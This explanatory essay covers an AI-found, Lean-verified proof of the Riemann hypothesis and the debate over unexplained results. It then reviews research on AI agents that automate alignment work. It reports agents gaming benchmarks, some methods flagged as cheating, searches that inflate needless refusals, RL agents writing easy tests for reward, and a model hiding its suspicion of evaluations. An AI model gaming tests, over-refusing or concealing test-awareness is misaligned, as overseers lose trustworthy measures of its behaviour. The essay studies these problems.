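The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted only of Lean code, without a paper.

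The code runs to 17 million lines. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have altered it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. According to Huxiu's *Lean and Mathlib jointly confirm Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026, in Chinese), the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

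Understanding the proof will take much longer. A written version comes to about 60,000 pages, as Frank Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, but later admitted that he was joking. At 20 pages a day, the proof would take more than eight years to read. Alpöge presumably knows the outline, since he guided Claude for months, and he has said that most of the text is probably unnecessary.

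Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo appeared the same day. Masullo had written it for people to read, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. So mathematicians could be sure of the computer-checked proof, which they couldn't read, but not of Masullo's.

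Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for an explanation. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if it is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the error in li(x) is less than

√x × ln(x) / 8π.

There are about 1.1 × 10^38 primes below 10^40, far too many to count one by one. The bound guarantees that li(x) is off by at most 3.7 × 10^20, so it gives the number correctly to about 17 digits. This result was conditional on the Riemann hypothesis until November and is now a theorem, as are many others that assumed the hypothesis.

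### What the Fields medallists object to

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat problem-solving as a benchmark, when for mathematicians it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing the people whose work they built on.

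Doctors have the same worry about surrogate endpoints. When people had to solve famous problems themselves, they almost always needed new ideas, so a solution was good evidence that understanding had advanced. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone gaining that understanding, just as flecainide removed extra heartbeats without saving lives. The comparison is imperfect because a true theorem is useful in its own right, but removing extra heartbeats has little value if the patient dies.

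Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, illustrates the declaration's point in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the next row was constant (6, 6). He never found a proof, but having tried helped him understand the relevant algebra much better later. Gowers thinks mathematicians can legitimately differ about why they want understanding. Some want it mainly so that they can solve problems, and he didn't sign because he doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong.

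The Association for Human Mathematics goes further than the declaration. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The point about certainty is weak, because mathematicians have never been fully certain about long human proofs either, and this proof has passed far stricter checks than most. The point about responsibility is stronger, because a human author, unlike a checker, can answer questions about why a step is there and whether the method would work elsewhere.

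The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. They admit that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians value, but changing the meaning of "proof" doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain.

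### The four-colour theorem as a precedent

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. He sees building on verified machine proofs as adding to their tools, and expects groups of mathematicians to work out later what is worth understanding. András Juhász of Oxford takes a similar view in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He wants to protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but doesn't want problems left unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

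The usual precedent is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (John D. Cook, 2026) calls theirs the first major computer-assisted proof. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer confirmed that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that no person could check by hand. It was also less secure than a Lean proof is today, because people had to trust a program written for the purpose. In 2005, Georges Gonthier produced a version that a general proof checker could verify.

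The explanation has taken even longer. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians returning to the problem have gained important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that represent such maps. The precedent shows that people can accept a result first and learn from it later, but in this case it took 50 years. People also understood Appel and Haken's strategy from the start, and only the long list of cases was beyond them. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians still have to find the main ideas in the code.

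The four-colour theorem was a single result, but OpenAI posted work on 372 problems in a day. If explaining each one took five person-years, explaining them all would take 1,860 person-years. AI systems can probably do much of this work, but people still have to learn what they produce. Daniel Lemire asks in *The four-colour theorem was only the start* (2026) whether a very bright 17-year-old would still choose to study mathematics. If few do, the promise to explain results later becomes much less believable.

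One of Jonathan Zittrain's worries is that unexplained answers may interact badly, as drugs that are safe alone sometimes do. This hardly applies to computer-checked proofs, because theorems proved from the same axioms can't conflict unless the axioms themselves are inconsistent. Mathematicians can therefore combine unexplained theorems safely, though people can still be left ignorant as such theorems accumulate.

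### Why other unexplained outputs are harder to accept

Lean can settle whether a proof is correct because the question is exact. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state with Mathlib's definitions, and nothing outside mathematics affects whether it is true. Nobody can state "this drug is safe" that exactly. A formal version would have to specify which harms count, how common they may be and in which patients. A list of harms written in 1957, when thalidomide went on sale, might well have omitted missing limbs. The proof would also need a complete and accurate description of the human body.

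People can prove useful things about technology when they can say exactly what they want it to do. Con-leche is an example, since "never accepts a false theorem" is a precise requirement for a program. The proofs about aircraft collision advice, by contrast, hold only under assumptions about how aircraft move. The more a requirement depends on the physical world or human behaviour, the more such assumptions its proof needs, and people have to take measurements to check them.

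The claim that an AI model is honest is hard to state formally, let alone prove. A formal definition would need some way to identify what the model believes and compare that with what it tells people. Developers could choose a requirement that is easier to state, such as that the model give equivalent answers to equivalent questions. But proving that a model always does this would not show that it is honest, because a model that told the same lie every time would also meet the requirement.

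## Training methods found by AI researchers

No proof checker can certify that an AI model is honest, so developers train models to be honest and then test them. People are slow to find better training methods, and AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents invented methods for making other AI models safer or easier to supervise. The agents scored higher than the human researchers in both studies. People can still read the methods, but the evidence that they work is almost entirely test scores, and the agents were searching for whatever raised those scores.

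### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak AI model label a set of examples, often wrongly, and then training a stronger model on those labels. A good training method gets the stronger model to perform nearly as well as if the labels had all been right.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The student model was about eight times the size of the teacher. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

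PGR = (a − w) / (s − w).

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and a is the student's accuracy when trained on the teacher's labels with the new method. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A method that leaves the student only as accurate as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

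Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The comparison was uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours and could invent new methods, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112 hours. But the agents cost $22 an hour, so a developer could easily afford more of them.

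The 0.97 is probably slightly too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score back each time, so they were using the held-out test to guide their search. Wen's group therefore took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and tried them on two new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

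The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training system Anthropic uses for its products. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of extracting the model's own opinions, which the method needs to correct bad labels. They describe the method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, as one of the agents' best ideas, while Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective one. If the researchers' description is right, this trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

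### Methods people can still read

One of the agents' stranger inventions, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75. It starts from the strong model's internal representation of each example, a long list of numbers in which similar examples have similar values. The method checks whether an example's neighbours have the same label from the weak teacher, and whether a simple formula can predict that label from the numbers. It combines these checks with two other signals to score each example, then trains the student only on the best-scoring half.

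Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but it makes sense once explained, because the teacher's label is more likely to be right if it agrees with the way the stronger model already groups the examples. The researchers say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. The agents usually removed parts of a method one at a time to see which ones mattered, so the explanations have some experimental support.

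People can understand a training method without understanding the model it produces. The student is still a neural network, and knowing how someone selected its training examples isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. People therefore know as little about a model trained with an agent's method as they would if a person had invented the method.

Anthropic expects the methods to become harder to understand. It warns of an "alien science" in which people cannot easily verify the ideas or notice that something has corrupted them. Wen and colleagues think this could happen if developers train AI researchers only to get good results, and they suggest also training them to make their work understandable to people.

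### Ten failures and a hidden test

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), dealt more directly with AI safety. It covered ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), making things up, and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to correct it in a small open model by training the model for about half an hour at a time.

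Three to five public tests, or benchmarks, measured each fault. For each one the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. They then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is

(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3).

A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 30% on all three has a geometric mean of 30%. The agents therefore needed methods that improved results on all three benchmarks.

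For each fault, the researchers properly held out one further benchmark. The agents never learned which one it was and could not read the account that stored its data. For prompt injection, the agents worked on ordinary text tasks, while the hidden benchmark tested a model while it used software tools. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a program in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for up to five turns. Another model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

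Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper that explained its method, the reasons for it, the earlier work it drew on and the data it would use. The system then froze the paper and later published it unchanged with the results, so the agent could not make up a rationale to fit them. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, which banned the use of test data and of answers from stronger models. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work.

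These papers are useful because the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. But a frozen paper records only what the agent did and why it expected the method to work. The method may work for another reason, just as lemon juice cured scurvy when people thought the acid was responsible.

For all ten faults, the top training method on the agents' leaderboard produced a model that beat the original on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied a leading method for each fault to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the audits, behaviour also improved for almost every fault and conversation length.

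The improvement varied a lot. For prompt injection, the average audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, so the trained model still deceived people fairly often or fairly badly. The best method for sycophancy closed about a quarter of the gap on the agents' own benchmarks.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a training method. The research team implemented and scored each method the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

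This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. The people could not test an idea, see what went wrong and try again, while the agents did this about 150 times for each fault. The geometric mean also puts a single attempt at a severe disadvantage, because the whole score is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's other abilities intact.

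A more informative experiment compared 30 new searches that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so for this kind of problem, an expert's suggestion added little to what the agents could find by reading the literature and experimenting. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method even used the same principle, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question.

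### How searching for a high score distorts it

An honest agent that tries 150 methods and reports the best one will still overstate its success, because the best score was probably due in part to luck. If all 150 methods are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. In the August study, the audits provided a fresh test because the researchers had not used them to choose the methods.

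A search can also produce a real improvement on one benchmark that does not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving one team of agents a single prompt injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. Three larger teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark (a test of whether a model resists attempts to trick it into helping with something harmful). Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks the team had not seen.

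Hidden tests don't catch everything either, as the April study had found. For many of its mathematics problems, the most common answer among the candidate solutions was the right one. One agent noticed this and told the student always to choose that answer, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. The researchers disqualified this entry and others like it. But methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder, out-of-distribution problems, because those problems had the same patterns. The text markers that the Covid-19 networks relied on were a similar kind of pattern.

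The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a larger model, with all ten safety measures scored together, the agents' highest-scoring attempt got 48 points and the best acceptable one got 22. Most of the difference came from refusals. The researchers had set a limit on needless refusals in advance, and 69 of the 73 attempts they rejected had broken it. The best acceptable attempt only just met it. A search for high scores will tend to push side effects as far as the rules allow, so the limits have to be strict enough that a model right at the edge is still acceptable.

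The main experiments set quite a loose limit on lost abilities. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected it only if the whole margin of error around its score lay below the original model's. The instruction-following test had 200 questions, so a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

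Any one of the ten falls could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't. If the training had no effect on following instructions and the runs were independent, the probability that all ten scores would fall is 1 in 1,024. The true probability is higher because the runs used the same questions and only five different original models, but the methods probably do make small models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues report the falls and say that their limit rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed.

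A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions after each run flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. The researchers reported none of the 39, and only one reached the top three for its fault. This is reassuring about the published results, but nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

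### A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Most of the August study used strong AI models to train weaker ones. Developers would more often need the reverse, with today's best model helping to train its successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some training in good behaviour, but not most of the training Anthropic gives its products.

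Sonnet 5 could create only training data, not new training methods. It had to address all ten faults together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made a fault significantly worse, increased needless refusals, or made the model more likely to suspect a test. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

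Getting this close with so few examples is impressive, since published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on this same audit, and 65% was the best of many attempts, so the real gap is probably wider than seven points. Chen and colleagues say they haven't tested whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

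All these scores, including those on deception benchmarks, are proxies for how people want a model to behave, just as the number of extra beats was a proxy for patients' health in the heart drug trial. The August study is stronger evidence than a single proxy would be, because the methods also improved results on hidden benchmarks and in open-ended conversations. However, all of these results show only how a model behaves while it is being tested.

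### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe and to judge whether it is. They argue that the plan could end very badly even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because people could be left with a convincing but wrong assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

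Their first reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 78 of the 100. If training eliminates exactly those errors, 22 remain, 18 of them subtle. The research is now much better, but a second review would find only about six of the 22, so reviewers could easily trust it too much. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for.

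The second reason is that different pieces of evidence may share the same flaw. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would pass any model, the chance that they all pass a dangerous one is at least 5%. Adding a hundred more studies that rest on that assumption would not bring the chance below 5%.

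AI research is especially vulnerable to shared blind spots because copies of one model have the same training and can produce many studies. In the August experiments, Claude models invented the methods, checked the code and looked for cheating, and a Claude model conducted and scored the audits. If these models share a blind spot about deception, the audits would not reveal it. The public benchmarks offer some protection because other research groups made most of them.

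Bowkis and colleagues also expect that methods for controlling AI systems far more capable than people may depend on arguments nobody can follow. Proof checkers won't help if such an argument rests on the claim that an experiment on a small model shows how a large one will behave.

Finally, they point out that deploying a very powerful model to find out whether it is safe could cause a catastrophe if it isn't. By contrast, when 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, later experiments that did little harm showed they were wrong.

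### What people can evaluate well

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful view a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which divides the research by how people can check it. Some of it aims to improve a single number, as in the two Anthropic studies. A lot of it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and test competing interpretations with more experiments. People have a good record of judging such science, so Carlsmith thinks we should be fairly optimistic about letting AI systems do it.

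He is less optimistic about conceptual work, where people can only think and argue. This includes deciding which dangers to plan for and combining many results into an overall case that a system is safe. But he suspects that people may not need major conceptual advances to build AI researchers as good as the best human ones. Those AI researchers could then run many experiments on how best to check the harder work.

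This reply doesn't remove the objection, because Carlsmith and Bowkis's group largely agree about which tasks are hard and differ mainly over how far the easier ones can take us. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experimental work is also full of small judgements, such as which behaviour to test for and how to present the results. In the August study, the researchers made many of these judgements themselves, choosing the ten faults and inspecting the benchmarks by hand before using them. The study supports Carlsmith's view that agents can do useful experimental work once people have made those choices, but it provides little evidence about whether agents could make the choices themselves.

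Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also relies on experiments, but for a different reason. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to validate safety techniques by experiment is "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves". On this view, having a good way to find out when an agent's training method fails matters more than being able to explain why it works.

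But Pachocki also says OpenAI's tests show that one of its main tools for this, reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, is becoming less dependable. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens tests of behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. These problems are serious if validation has to replace explanation, because better training methods don't solve them.

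### Rewarding only steps that make sense in advance

Another approach is to train AI systems so that they have less reason to adopt plans people can't follow. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), proposes a way to do this in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

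In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

An agent can therefore learn to take a strange first step because it leads to a large reward ten steps later, even if no person would see the connection. MONA replaces the second term, so training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval.

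The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. Training makes well-rated steps more likely, and later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer judged each step sensible when the agent took it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a programming task with two steps. An AI model first wrote up to ten tests for a program, then wrote the program. For the first step it earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. For the second, the reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at such tasks for training to make much difference.)

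Tests can be correct but nearly useless, as when ten tests all have the same right answer and a program passes by always giving it. Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes a program that is scored on them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the program earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the agent for the total, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.4 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the first step only for the tests' correctness, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier.

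The results fitted this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on good tests that it had never seen. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The researchers used the same rewards for both methods. Unlike monitoring, MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to detect it.

MONA does not prevent a trick that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. An agent can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. And the overseer must approve each step before seeing its results. In another experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened after the step, and the model learned to cheat again.

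MONA also gives up some discoveries that nobody can justify beforehand. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Winning at Go is clearly defined, so a surprising way to win is good. If the reward is imperfect, a surprising way to get a high score may be a brilliant idea or a way of exploiting the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

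AI researchers trained with MONA might lose some useful ideas too. Wen and colleagues say their agents succeeded in many directions the authors had expected to fail, and an overseer with those expectations might have rated the first steps poorly. The loss may be small, though, because a sensible overseer can approve an experiment that uses few resources without expecting it to work, and the next step is easier to judge once the results are in. The ideas most at risk are those that need many resource-intensive steps before anyone can see their value.

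In January 2025, Farquhar's group did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time. They thought developers could still detect most cheating and correct it before it did great harm, and they advised improving monitoring first. They would consider MONA earlier for a safety property so important that even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable.
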